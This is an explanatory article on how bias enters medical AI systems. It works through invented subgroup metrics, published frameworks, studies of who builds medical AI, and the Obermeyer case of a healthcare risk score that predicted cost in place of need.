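# Sources of bias in medical AI: developers, training data, proxy variables and testing

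## How a medical AI system is made and what counts as bias

Medical AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from the records of past patients and apply them to new patients. Some look for disease in X-rays and other scans, some monitor readings from wearable devices, and some estimate how likely a patient is to become seriously ill. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 882 medical devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology, according to *Bias recognition and mitigation strategies in artificial intelligence healthcare applications* (Hasanzadeh, Josephson and colleagues, 2025). A medical AI system is biased when it works less well, or does less good, for some subgroups of patients than for others. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic such as sex, race, age, income, language or country.

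Bias can enter a medical AI system at any step from the first planning meeting to daily use in a clinic. The invented example below illustrates these steps.

### From the first meeting to the clinic

A hospital network with 10,000 chronically ill patients wants to offer extra care to those most likely to get worse. Each patient chosen would get a weekly call from a nurse, help with medicines and faster appointments. The network can afford about 1,250 places and wants to use a model to pick the patients.

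First, two managers, three data scientists and a doctor from the main hospital form a team. If none of them knows how patients in the poorer districts use the network, they may not notice that the plan leaves those patients out.

The team then chooses a problem and a target, which is the quantity the system will predict. Medical records have no field for "needs extra care", so the team uses something they do contain, an emergency hospital stay within the next 12 months. This stand-in is called a proxy target. It introduces bias if some patients are as ill as others but go to hospital less often because they live far away or fear the bill.

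Next the team gathers patient records. Each record holds the patient's age, diagnoses, test results and past visits, and a label, which is the recorded value of the target for that patient (1 for an emergency stay, 0 for none). If the rural clinics keep their files on a different computer system and the team leaves those files out, rural patients will be under-represented, meaning that they make up a smaller share of the data than of the people the system will serve.

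Training comes after that. The model is a formula *f* that turns a patient's inputs *x* into a predicted risk between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the numbers inside the formula to make the average error over all *n* records as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of patient *i*, and *L* is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. If 90% of the records come from one subgroup, so do 90% of the terms in this sum, and a warning sign that matters only in the smaller subgroup has little effect on the result.

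The model gives each patient a numerical risk score, but the nurses need a yes-or-no answer. The team therefore chooses a threshold that will fill the available places, and the system flags patients who score above it. If the model underestimates risk in one subgroup, a shared threshold will leave more of that subgroup's sick patients unflagged.

The team tests the system on records kept out of the training data, but a single average over all of them can hide a failure in a small subgroup. Once the network puts the system into use, the patients may differ from those in the old records (a distribution shift), and nurses may act on a flag more readily for some people than for others. The last step is monitoring, which compares predictions with what happens later. This comparison is misleading if extra care keeps correctly flagged patients out of hospital, because they then look like false alarms.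 Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications on bias in diagnostic systems and found that only seven described any monitoring of fairness after release.

### Measuring performance in two subgroups

Suppose the test covers all 10,000 patients, using one year of records from before the extra care began. The patients fall into two subgroups, A and B.

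| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stay, flagged | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Emergency stay, not flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No emergency stay, flagged | 405 | 40 | 445 |
| No emergency stay, not flagged | 7,695 | 760 | 8,455 |
| Total patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sum of predicted risks | 900 | 120 | 1,020 |

Accuracy, the share of patients the system classified correctly, is (800 + 8,455) / 10,000, or about 93%. But a system that flagged nobody would reach 89%, because most patients have no emergency stay, so four other measures are more useful to the team.

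Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. It is 80% in group A (720 of 900) and 40% in group B (80 of 200), so the system misses three in five group B patients who have the condition.

The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the system flags. It is 5% in both groups (405 / 8,100 and 40 / 800).

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 720 / 1,125, or 64%, in group A and 80 / 120, or 67%, in group B. The system looks slightly better for group B by this measure because emergency stays are twice as common there. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of patients who have the condition, the positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *p* were 10% in group B, as it is in group A, the positive predictive value for group B would be 47%.

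Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. The predicted risks in group A add up to 900 emergency stays, and 900 happened. In group B they add up to 120, but 200 happened, so the average predicted risk was 12% and the true rate was 20%. Across all patients, the average predicted risk was 10.2% and the true rate was 11%, close enough that a team might not look further. A fuller check is to sort patients by predicted risk and see, for instance, whether one in five of those with a score of 20% later had an emergency stay.

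A team that reported only accuracy, the false positive rate and positive predictive value would have found nothing wrong with this system. Chance does not explain the gap in sensitivity, since the 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 83% in group A and about 33% to 47% in group B.

The invented gap of 40 percentage points is wider than most real ones. Alluhaibi found published sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 points between subgroups defined by sex, age or race in two large public collections of chest X-rays. High sensitivity can also mislead when it is reported without the false positive rate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test for an enlarged heart in which an algorithm searched for subgroups that the usual patient categories would not reveal. In one subgroup, sensitivity was 98.4%, but the false positive rate was 98.3%, so the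 system was flagging almost everyone.

Which measure matters most depends on the consequences of a mistake. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* notes that a missed case may delay treatment, while a false alarm may cause anxiety, needless tests and wasted resources. In the extra-care programme, a false alarm uses some phone calls and a place, while a miss may lead to an avoidable hospital stay, so the team should worry most about sensitivity. The team cannot require every measure to be equal across subgroups, because calibration and error rates generally cannot both match when a condition is more common in one subgroup than in another.

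### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, a tendency for an estimate to miss the truth in the same direction however much data goes into it. The predicted risks for group B are biased in this sense because they are 8 points too low on average. A model that overestimated everybody's risk by 8 points would be just as biased, even though it would treat A and B alike. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) compares four published definitions of bias, including one from the medical literature that covers errors that harm "all or some patients".

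This first meaning causes confusion in reviews of the field. Hasanzadeh and colleagues cite an assessment of 555 AI models for psychiatric diagnosis from brain scans, which rated 83% of the studies at high risk of bias. Such ratings come from checklists for judging whether a study's design and analysis could have distorted its results. A study can fail the checklist even if its model works equally well for everyone, and a careful study can pass even if it finds that its model fails women.

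The second meaning is a gap in performance between subgroups, such as 80% sensitivity in one and 40% in another. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) uses the term "group-wise model performance disparities". Anyone with the table of counts can compute such a gap without judging whether it is wrong.

The third meaning, an unjust outcome, does require that view. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) treats detecting a gap as only a first step, because whether the gap is unfair depends on what the system is for, whom it affects, how large the gap is, and wider ethical and clinical considerations. A performance gap and an unjust outcome can each occur without the other. Low sensitivity in group B would do little harm if a separate programme already visited all of that group's patients at home. A system with identical sensitivity in both groups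 could still produce an unjust result if the nurses phoned only during working hours and most of group B worked shifts.

Many definitions combine these meanings. Hasanzadeh and colleagues define bias as any "systematic and/or unfair difference" in how predictions arise for different patient populations that could lead to unequal care. The "and/or" leaves open whether a difference must be unfair to count as bias. That may be one reason specialists misunderstand each other. In interviews for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, experts disagreed about what to do about bias, and even about whether it exists.

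### Why a gap in outcomes does not reveal its cause

Suppose the network launches its programme, and the extra care prevents half of the emergency stays among patients the system correctly flags. The next year, with a similar mix of patients, emergency stays fall from 900 to 540 in group A and from 200 to 160 in group B, which brings the rates to 6% and 16%. A journalist who saw only those two rates might well blame the algorithm for the gap.

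The gap is 10 percentage points. It was also 10 points before the launch, when the rates were 10% and 20%, and each group's rate has since fallen by 4 points. So the system did not widen the gap in points compared with having no system, though the ratio between the groups' rates rose from 2 to 2.7. If the model had found 80% of the patients at risk in group B, as it did in group A, group B would have had 120 emergency stays, a rate of 12%, and the gap would have shrunk to 6 points. The model's lower sensitivity in group B therefore accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The other 6 come from whatever already made group B sicker, perhaps poor housing or understaffed clinics, and from the limits of the programme itself.

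To show that a system caused a gap in outcomes, researchers need to compare those outcomes with results from the years before its launch or from similar clinics that don't use it, or, best of all, run a randomised trial.

*Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) argues that a model may reasonably perform differently between subgroups that differ in their risk of disease. For example, men have a higher risk than women of the most common type of lung cancer. The paper also criticises researchers for mostly reporting a performance gap and then either stopping there or retraining the model to even out the numbers, which in some studies only made the model fragile. Several groups of researchers have instead drawn up frameworks for finding out where a gap comes from.

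### How published frameworks divide the sources of bias

The framework that much later work builds on comes from two computer scientists at MIT. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, objected to the habit of blaming every failure on "biased data", a phrase too broad to point to a remedy. They named six sources of harm. The revised version, by Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, has seven:

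- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they describe leads the model to harmful results.
- Representation bias: the data contain too few examples of some part of the population.
- Measurement bias: the recorded inputs or labels are poor stand-ins for the real thing, or are worse stand-ins for some groups.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups in which the same inputs mean different things.
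- Learning bias, the addition of 2021: choices in training, such as what to optimise, widen the gaps.
- Evaluation bias: the test data or the chosen measures do not reflect the people the system will serve.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something other than the problem it was built to solve.

Suresh and Guttag open with an example that shows why the distinctions matter. A researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and sees the model improve. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also adds more data, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice. Suresh and Guttag then describe the whole process mathematically as a chain of functions. One function samples people from the population, others turn their real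 characteristics into recorded inputs and labels, and later ones represent the model, the test and the final decision. Collecting more data changes only the sampling function. In the invented hospital network, more records from group B would help if the model had seen too few such patients, but they would not fix the problem that emergency stays understate how ill those patients are.

Later medical frameworks cover more of a system's life. Hasanzadeh and colleagues use six phases: conception, data collection, pre-processing, algorithm development and validation, clinical deployment, and post-deployment surveillance. Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2026) also use six in *Bias and Fairness Across the Healthcare AI Lifecycle*, but they make evaluation its own stage and combine the data work into one. Of the nine frameworks that Arias-Duart and colleagues compared, all had stages for data,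 modelling and deployment, but only five included the choice of problem and two included monitoring after release. A team using a framework that omits the choice of problem could complete every stage without asking whether an emergency stay was the right thing to predict.

The frameworks also define the same terms differently. Suresh and Guttag use "aggregation bias" to mean applying one formula to groups that need different ones, while Hasanzadeh and colleagues place it in data preparation and give the handling of missing values as an example. Hasanzadeh and colleagues also classify a widely used risk score that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs as a case of "feature selection bias", which suggests a fault in the inputs. But cost was the score's target, so the fault would be measurement bias under Suresh and Guttag's definitions. The difference matters in practice because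 a team that searched the inputs for the fault would not find it.

Researchers also disagree about which source matters most. Hasanzadeh and colleagues say the dominant source is human bias, meaning the attitudes and institutional habits that shape records and design choices, but they give no count to support this ranking. Alluhaibi counted the sources of bias reported in publications and found that 38% were data representation, 21% algorithmic design, and 19% labels and annotation. His scheme has no category for human bias, so he would probably have counted prejudice in a doctor's diagnosis as a problem with labels. The percentages also reflect what researchers chose to write about, and an unbalanced dataset is much easier to spot than a badly chosen prediction target.

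## Who builds medical AI and whether it changes the result

If human attitudes are the main source of bias, as Hasanzadeh and colleagues hold, then changing who builds a system should make it fairer. Researchers have documented who builds medical AI in some detail, but they know much less about whether a team's make-up affects how well its system works for each subgroup. In the most direct experiment on that question, engineers were asked to predict maths scores rather than medical outcomes.

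### Who the builders are

Nobody keeps a register of medical AI developers, so researchers count the people who write papers about it instead. For *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), Celi, Cellini and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for AI papers published in 2019 and found 30,576. Reviewers screened a random 2,000 of them and judged that 368, or 18%, were original clinical studies using AI. The researchers then trained a language model to imitate those judgements and had it sort the rest, which gave 7,314 papers, or 24% of the total. The model accepted a larger share than the reviewers did, so some of these papers probably do not belong.

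In medical research, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is usually the senior researcher. Men were 73.6% of first authors and 79.5% of last authors. (The paper's combined figure of 74.1% doesn't quite fit these shares, which average nearly 77%.) Most authors in both positions were data experts such as statisticians, while medical specialists were 36.5% of first authors and 41.4% of last authors. Among authors in any position, 24% worked in China and 18% in the United States. More than half of the datasets also came from these two countries.

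*Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined 690 clinical decision instruments, the scores and rules that doctors use to diagnose a condition or estimate a risk. All came from MDCalc, a popular website for such tools. Most are much simpler than AI (half use five inputs or fewer, and the oldest dates from 1917), but their developers, like AI developers, had to choose an outcome, a set of inputs and a group of patients. Of the instruments' 3,819 authors, 71% were men. North America accounted for 52% of all the authors and Europe for 31%.

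Both studies inferred gender from names rather than asking people. Celi and colleagues used Genderize.io, a service that returns the gender more common among people with a given first name. Obra and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to say in one word whether each name was more common for a male or a female. To check its answers, they drew 150 authors at random and looked for pronouns on their homepages. They found pronouns for 81 authors, and the model was right about 80 of them. The other 69 went unchecked, and their names may have been harder to classify. The team also had to drop 125 instruments from this analysis, for reasons such as authors publishing under initials.

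Both methods sort everyone into two genders, and both work better for some names than for others. Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Power of Open Health Data* that Genderize.io is less reliable for East African, South and Southeast Asian, and Arabic names. If mistakes were equally likely for men and women, they would pull the result towards 50%, and the real male majority would be slightly larger than reported. If a tool tends to guess "male" for unfamiliar names, it would instead overstate the male majority.

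The counts by country have a similar weakness because they use the address of each author's employer. Celi and colleagues note that they come from Australia, Canada, the Philippines, France and Germany as well as the US, but their affiliations would count them all as American. Authors are also only a stand-in for the people who build medical AI, since engineers at a company may never publish a paper.

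### How a team could shape a system

A team chooses which problem to work on before it writes any code. A group of imaging specialists will probably build a tool that reads images. Patients whose illness does not show up on a scan gain nothing from that tool, even if it performs equally well across patient groups.

The team also chooses an outcome and a set of patients. Obra and colleagues give the example of the Kruis score, a tool for diagnosing irritable bowel syndrome. Its developers enrolled a high proportion of women, which fits Western countries, where the condition is more common in women. In Asia it is equally common in both sexes, so a team there might well have recruited differently and produced a different score.

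Who is on a team may also affect which errors it notices. In the invented hospital network, a nurse from a rural clinic would probably have asked why so few rural patients appeared in the records.

An argument against putting much weight on developers' characteristics is that a team can measure a system's sensitivity in a subgroup without belonging to it. A table of results by subgroup would show the gap to any team that made one, and a person from the affected subgroup may lack both the technical skill and the authority to fix it. Obra and colleagues themselves consider the link between authors' characteristics and bias weaker than the link between patients' characteristics and bias. They suggest that authors may matter indirectly, by influencing which outcomes they study and which patients they enrol.

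### Which medical problems attract builders

The choice of problem is the easiest of these influences to check, because regulators publish lists of finished products. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analysed all 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between September 1995 and December 2025, grouping them by the FDA panel responsible for each.

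| Panel | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,094 | 76.5% |
| Cardiovascular | 136 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 4.5% |
| Anaesthesiology | 26 | 1.8% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 24 | 1.7% |
| Haematology | 20 | 1.4% |
| Ophthalmology | 10 | 0.7% |
| Pathology | 9 | 0.6% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 4 | 0.3% |
| All others | 42 | 2.9% |

None of the devices came under a psychiatry or behavioural health panel, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a news report on another analysis of the same list. This is partly because the FDA has no separate psychiatry panel and classes computerised therapy for psychiatric disorders as a neurological device, so a few mental health tools may be among the 65 devices in neurology. A later count during 2026, in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based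 Medical Devices*, lists 1,230 devices in radiology and 154 in cardiology.

Much of this pattern has little to do with who the developers are. Lee and Youn note that radiology adopted a standard digital image format in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before most other specialties had anything comparable. Reading a scan also breaks down into well-defined tasks, and scanner manufacturers could add AI to machines they already sold.

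The type of company does make a difference, though. Lee and Youn compared large incumbents (founded before 2000, with more than 1,000 employees) with start-ups (founded in 2010 or later and still at an early stage). Incumbents had 27 devices outside radiology and 358 in it, odds of 0.075. Start-ups had 262 outside and 666 in it, odds of 0.39, about five times as high. After Lee and Youn adjusted for the period in which the FDA authorised each device, the odds ratio was 5.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.33 to 7.79. The interval widened to between 2.04 and 12.71 when they accounted for many devices coming from the same firm. Technology companies had an even higher share of devices outside radiology, but they had only 13 devices in total.

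A plausible reason is that a scanner manufacturer wants software that helps sell scanners, while a start-up has no scanners to sell. But Lee and Youn did not study how companies make decisions, and the choice of problem could come first, since a doctor who wants a tool for a neglected problem may found a start-up to build it. Start-ups also make 61% of the radiology devices, so they too often work where medical images are available.

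Radiology's share of new devices fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Among the smaller fields, neurology added the most devices, rising from 6 to 45. The gap between start-ups and incumbents did not change significantly over the years, and Lee and Youn suggest that the shift away from radiology may reflect a growing number of start-ups more than any change in what start-ups do. Their data cover types of firm but not the gender, ethnicity or nationality of the people in them, so they can't show whether more diverse founders would pick different problems. Authorisation also doesn't mean that hospitals use a device.

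### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether it matters who writes the code. They gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same job under different conditions. Most were attending a bootcamp at a large research university, where the job was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers recruited online. The group was 71% male, and 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and only about 5% Black or Latino.

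Each engineer had to write an algorithm that predicts an adult's score on a maths test from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. The training data came from an OECD survey of adult skills. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

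- Biased data, a sample tilted towards people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
- Better data, a sample without that tilt.
- Biased data plus a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- Biased data plus the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

Within each condition they also varied the rewards for good performance.

Because the researchers knew the real test score of every person in the survey, they could see whether an algorithm consistently rated some people too low. They also included candidates who were identical except for gender and compared the predictions.

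Training data had the largest effect on bias. Engineers with the better sample produced less biased predictions, and about a third of that benefit came from extra effort. They worked more hours and responded more strongly to rewards, presumably because an hour of work achieves more with good data. The researchers found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a psychological test for unconscious associations between gender and careers.

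The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their errors rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

One result does favour mixed teams. Errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender, so two men were more likely to misjudge the same people in the same direction. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman avoided some of that duplication and improved performance. The size of such a gain follows from a standard formula. If two models have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the variance of their averaged error is

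σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging the two models reduces this to 8.7 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 7.1 points if the correlation is zero. But averaging cannot remove an error that both models share. If the man's model and the woman's model both underrate female candidates by 5 points, their average does too.

Part of this should carry over to medicine, because hospital records can also leave people out, and no engineer can learn a pattern from missing patients. But the researchers had already made most of the choices through which a medical team could make a difference. They had picked the problem, the target and the data, and each engineer worked alone. The result therefore concerns what people do with a dataset they are given, and does not show that a team's background is irrelevant when the team decides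 what to predict or which clinics' records to include. The researchers also assigned the biased data at random, whereas somebody chooses the data in a hospital, and a biased or careless team may be the reason the data are biased.

The maths scores were also unusually clean labels, because everyone in the survey had taken the test. In medicine, a record without a diagnosis may belong to a healthy patient or to a sick one whom nobody examined, and telling which is more likely can take clinical experience. Only about 20 of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

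### What developers report about their own work

Interviews can cover the decisions that the maths experiment left out. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. None of the projects was medical. One translated sign language, and a team member said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another interviewee described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. Others recalled that teams with both men and women had spotted features designed around men's experiences.

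These accounts of people noticing what their colleagues had missed are believable, but they do not show how much the systems improved. The researchers did not test the systems or compare the projects with similar ones run by less diverse teams. The interviewees were not anonymous and may have given answers that sounded good. None of them reported any conflict, though earlier research on diverse software teams has found plenty, and de Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that questions about reducing bias may have encouraged a positive view. The clearest example also makes it hard to separate identity from expertise. A deaf colleague on a sign language project knows how its users communicate, but a team might have gained some of that knowledge by testing early versions with deaf users.

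*Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups with 13 people who develop medical AI at five US academic institutions. Six were women, and only one identified as White. The participants were well aware of under-representation and named bias in training data as the main ethical problem in their work. One, who worked on radiation therapy, said a model based purely on the team's data seemed "not very fair for Black people or Asian people" and that the team was currently facing this issue.

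This fairly diverse group had noticed the problem with their data but had not solved it. Few of the participants had any formal training in ethics, and they learned about it from papers, supervisors and social media. One started to take ethics seriously only after journal reviewers raised it, and admitted to still not knowing what the problems were. Another preferred to concentrate on accuracy. Thirteen volunteers, seven of them graduate students or research assistants, can't show how common these experiences are, but their accounts do show that a developer can recognise a gap in the data without having the means to fill it.

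The participants asked for checklists, bioethicists on their teams, ethics boards with some knowledge of AI, and more data sharing between institutions. The maths experiment gives some reason to put data sharing first. Better data reduced bias there, while most of the engineers who received written advice ignored it.

### The argument for Team Cards

In *Introducing the Team Card*, Modise, Avanaki and colleagues (2025) propose that medical AI systems come with a document about the people who made them. A Team Card lists the team's roles, expertise, institutions and locations, along with whatever members are willing to disclose about their identities. It also describes how their backgrounds may have influenced the project and what they did to reduce any bias they foresaw.

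The proposal is based on the idea that researchers' training and experience affect their decisions at every stage, including how they judge whether a system works. Better data alone would therefore not be enough, because the same people would still be making decisions about it. Modise and colleagues argue that diverse teams are better at finding blind spots, and that a written record would push teams to look for them. If enough teams filled in cards, researchers could also compare the cards with the finished systems' performance to find out whether diversity reduces bias.

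With that last point, the authors concede that the evidence is still missing. To support the claim about diverse teams, the paper cites research on citation counts, company performance and doctors' diagnoses, none of which measures whether an AI system performs equally well across subgroups. The 16 authors, who came from a wide range of countries and professions, tried the card only on themselves while writing the paper and did not use it to build an AI system. They report that their social diversity did not by itself produce different ways of thinking, which required deliberate discussion and self-criticism.

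Any team would benefit from the card's prompts to explain how it defined the problem, check how closely a proxy matches what it wants to know, and test the system where it will be used. The case for disclosing identities is weaker. Disclosure is voluntary, may expose private information, and does not give a hospital the system's sensitivity for any subgroup of its patients.

### Diverse authors, one hospital's patients

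A team can also look international but train its system on a very narrow group of patients. MIMIC, a free database of intensive care records, is the clearest example. Gorijavolu and colleagues examined who wrote 30,049 papers that cite MIMIC or one of three other large health databases, up to the end of 2025.

| Database | Whose data it holds | Authors in low- and middle-income countries | Women among authors |
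|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Patients of one Boston hospital | 41.8% | 31.8% |
| UK Biobank | About 500,000 volunteers aged 40–69 | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| OpenSAFELY | About 58 million primary care patients in England | 17.4% | 41.7% |
| All of Us | US volunteers, recruited to reflect the country's diversity | 4.3% | 43.2% |

Researchers in low- and middle-income countries make up 43.8% of first authors and 41.5% of last authors on work that cites MIMIC. Yet the patients all come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and most are insured city dwellers. A model trained on MIMIC by a researcher in Kampala therefore learns from Boston's patients, equipment and doctors' habits. All of Us has the opposite combination, with deliberately diverse participants but very few authors from poorer countries.

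MIMIC is widely used because it is free, requires only an online training course, and is small enough to analyse on a personal computer. Its organisers have also run data competitions in more than 30 countries, but the database contains the same patients' records whoever uses it.

The 41.8% should be interpreted with care because low- and middle-income countries include China, which supplied more authors than any other country in the 2019 count by Celi and colleagues. A paper that cites MIMIC also may not use its data, and 43% of the citing papers are in computer science, where researchers often use the database as a convenient way to test methods they never intend for patients. The studies are not fully independent, since Leo Celi, who led the 2019 count, also co-wrote the Team Card proposal and the MIMIC comparison and helped create MIMIC.

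Gorijavolu and colleagues say the more fundamental question is whether researchers who work with MIMIC go on to build open databases in their own health systems, which would give developers data on local patients.

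## When the system predicts the wrong quantity

Even good local data will not help a team that uses them to predict the wrong quantity. The invented hospital network predicted emergency hospital stays as a proxy for need. Real hospitals and insurers do the same with other quantities they already record, such as bills and diagnoses. The best-documented case is a commercial risk score that predicted how much each patient would cost.

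### A risk score for extra care

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms of this type. By industry estimates, such algorithms were applied to about 200 million Americans a year at the time. Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records.

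The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

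Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Physical measurements and blood tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a difference associated with 7.6% higher mortality in earlier trials.

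The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient whenever that patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

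The gap arose because the algorithm predicted total medical spending in the coming year. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Overall averages don't show this difference, because Black patients had higher average spending ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

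Lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes towards Black patients. They did not measure how much each contributed. Black patients also had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but spent more on emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some received treatment only once they were very ill.

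### Perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

A more accurate model would not have solved the problem. Suppose each chronic condition costs $1,000 a year in group A but only $800 in group B, because patients in group B get less treatment for the same illness. A model predicts next year's costs without error, and a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $4,000.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets in |
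|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,400 | Nobody |
| 4 | $4,000 | $3,200 | Group A only |
| 5 | $5,000 | $4,000 | Both groups |

Patients in group A need at least four conditions to get a place, and patients in group B need at least five. If each group has 100 patients with four conditions and 50 with five, the programme admits 150 people from group A and 50 from group B, although the two groups are equally ill.

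The usual tests would not detect a problem, because they compare predictions with the recorded label, which is cost. Everyone with a predicted cost of $4,000 goes on to cost $4,000, so calibration is perfect in both groups. The model also identifies every patient who will cost at least $4,000 and nobody else, so its sensitivity is 100% and its false positive rate is zero. More data would not help either, because the model already predicts cost without error.

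The real score passed the same kind of test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Anyone who checked only costs would have concluded that the algorithm treated both groups about equally.

A test for a proxy target therefore has to use the quantity that matters. If *N* is need and *R* is the score, the proxy favours one group when, at some score *r*,

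E[*N* | *R* = *r*, group A] ≠ E[*N* | *R* = *r*, group B]

At the same score, the groups have different average needs. In the example, people with a score of *r* dollars have an average of *r*/1,000 conditions in group A and *r*/800 in group B. At $4,000, that is four conditions in group A and five in group B. At $8,000, it is eight and ten.

Such a gap can come from choosing the wrong target or from predicting the right one badly for one group. A team can tell these faults apart by repeating the comparison with the proxy in place of need. If the groups have matching costs at equal scores but differ in health, as they did with the real score, the problem is the target.

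Obermeyer and several co-authors later wrote a guide for organisations that want to audit their algorithms. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes its conclusion that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that aim at the right target but miss it for underserved groups. Ordinary quality checks offer little protection against this error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity assessment, because it is well recorded and reliably measures how much care people use.

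### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and leaving out race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, in data not used for training.

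| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the selected patients, to 26.7%. The selected patients still accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, almost as much as before. The share of Black patients rose much less than in the earlier simulation, where it reached 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate.

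Even a hospital interested only in its budget would have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. There was a case for predicting total costs, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients who will cost the most might seem to offer the largest savings. But care management saves money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

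The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used past records, so it shows that the ranking became fairer but not whether any patient became healthier.

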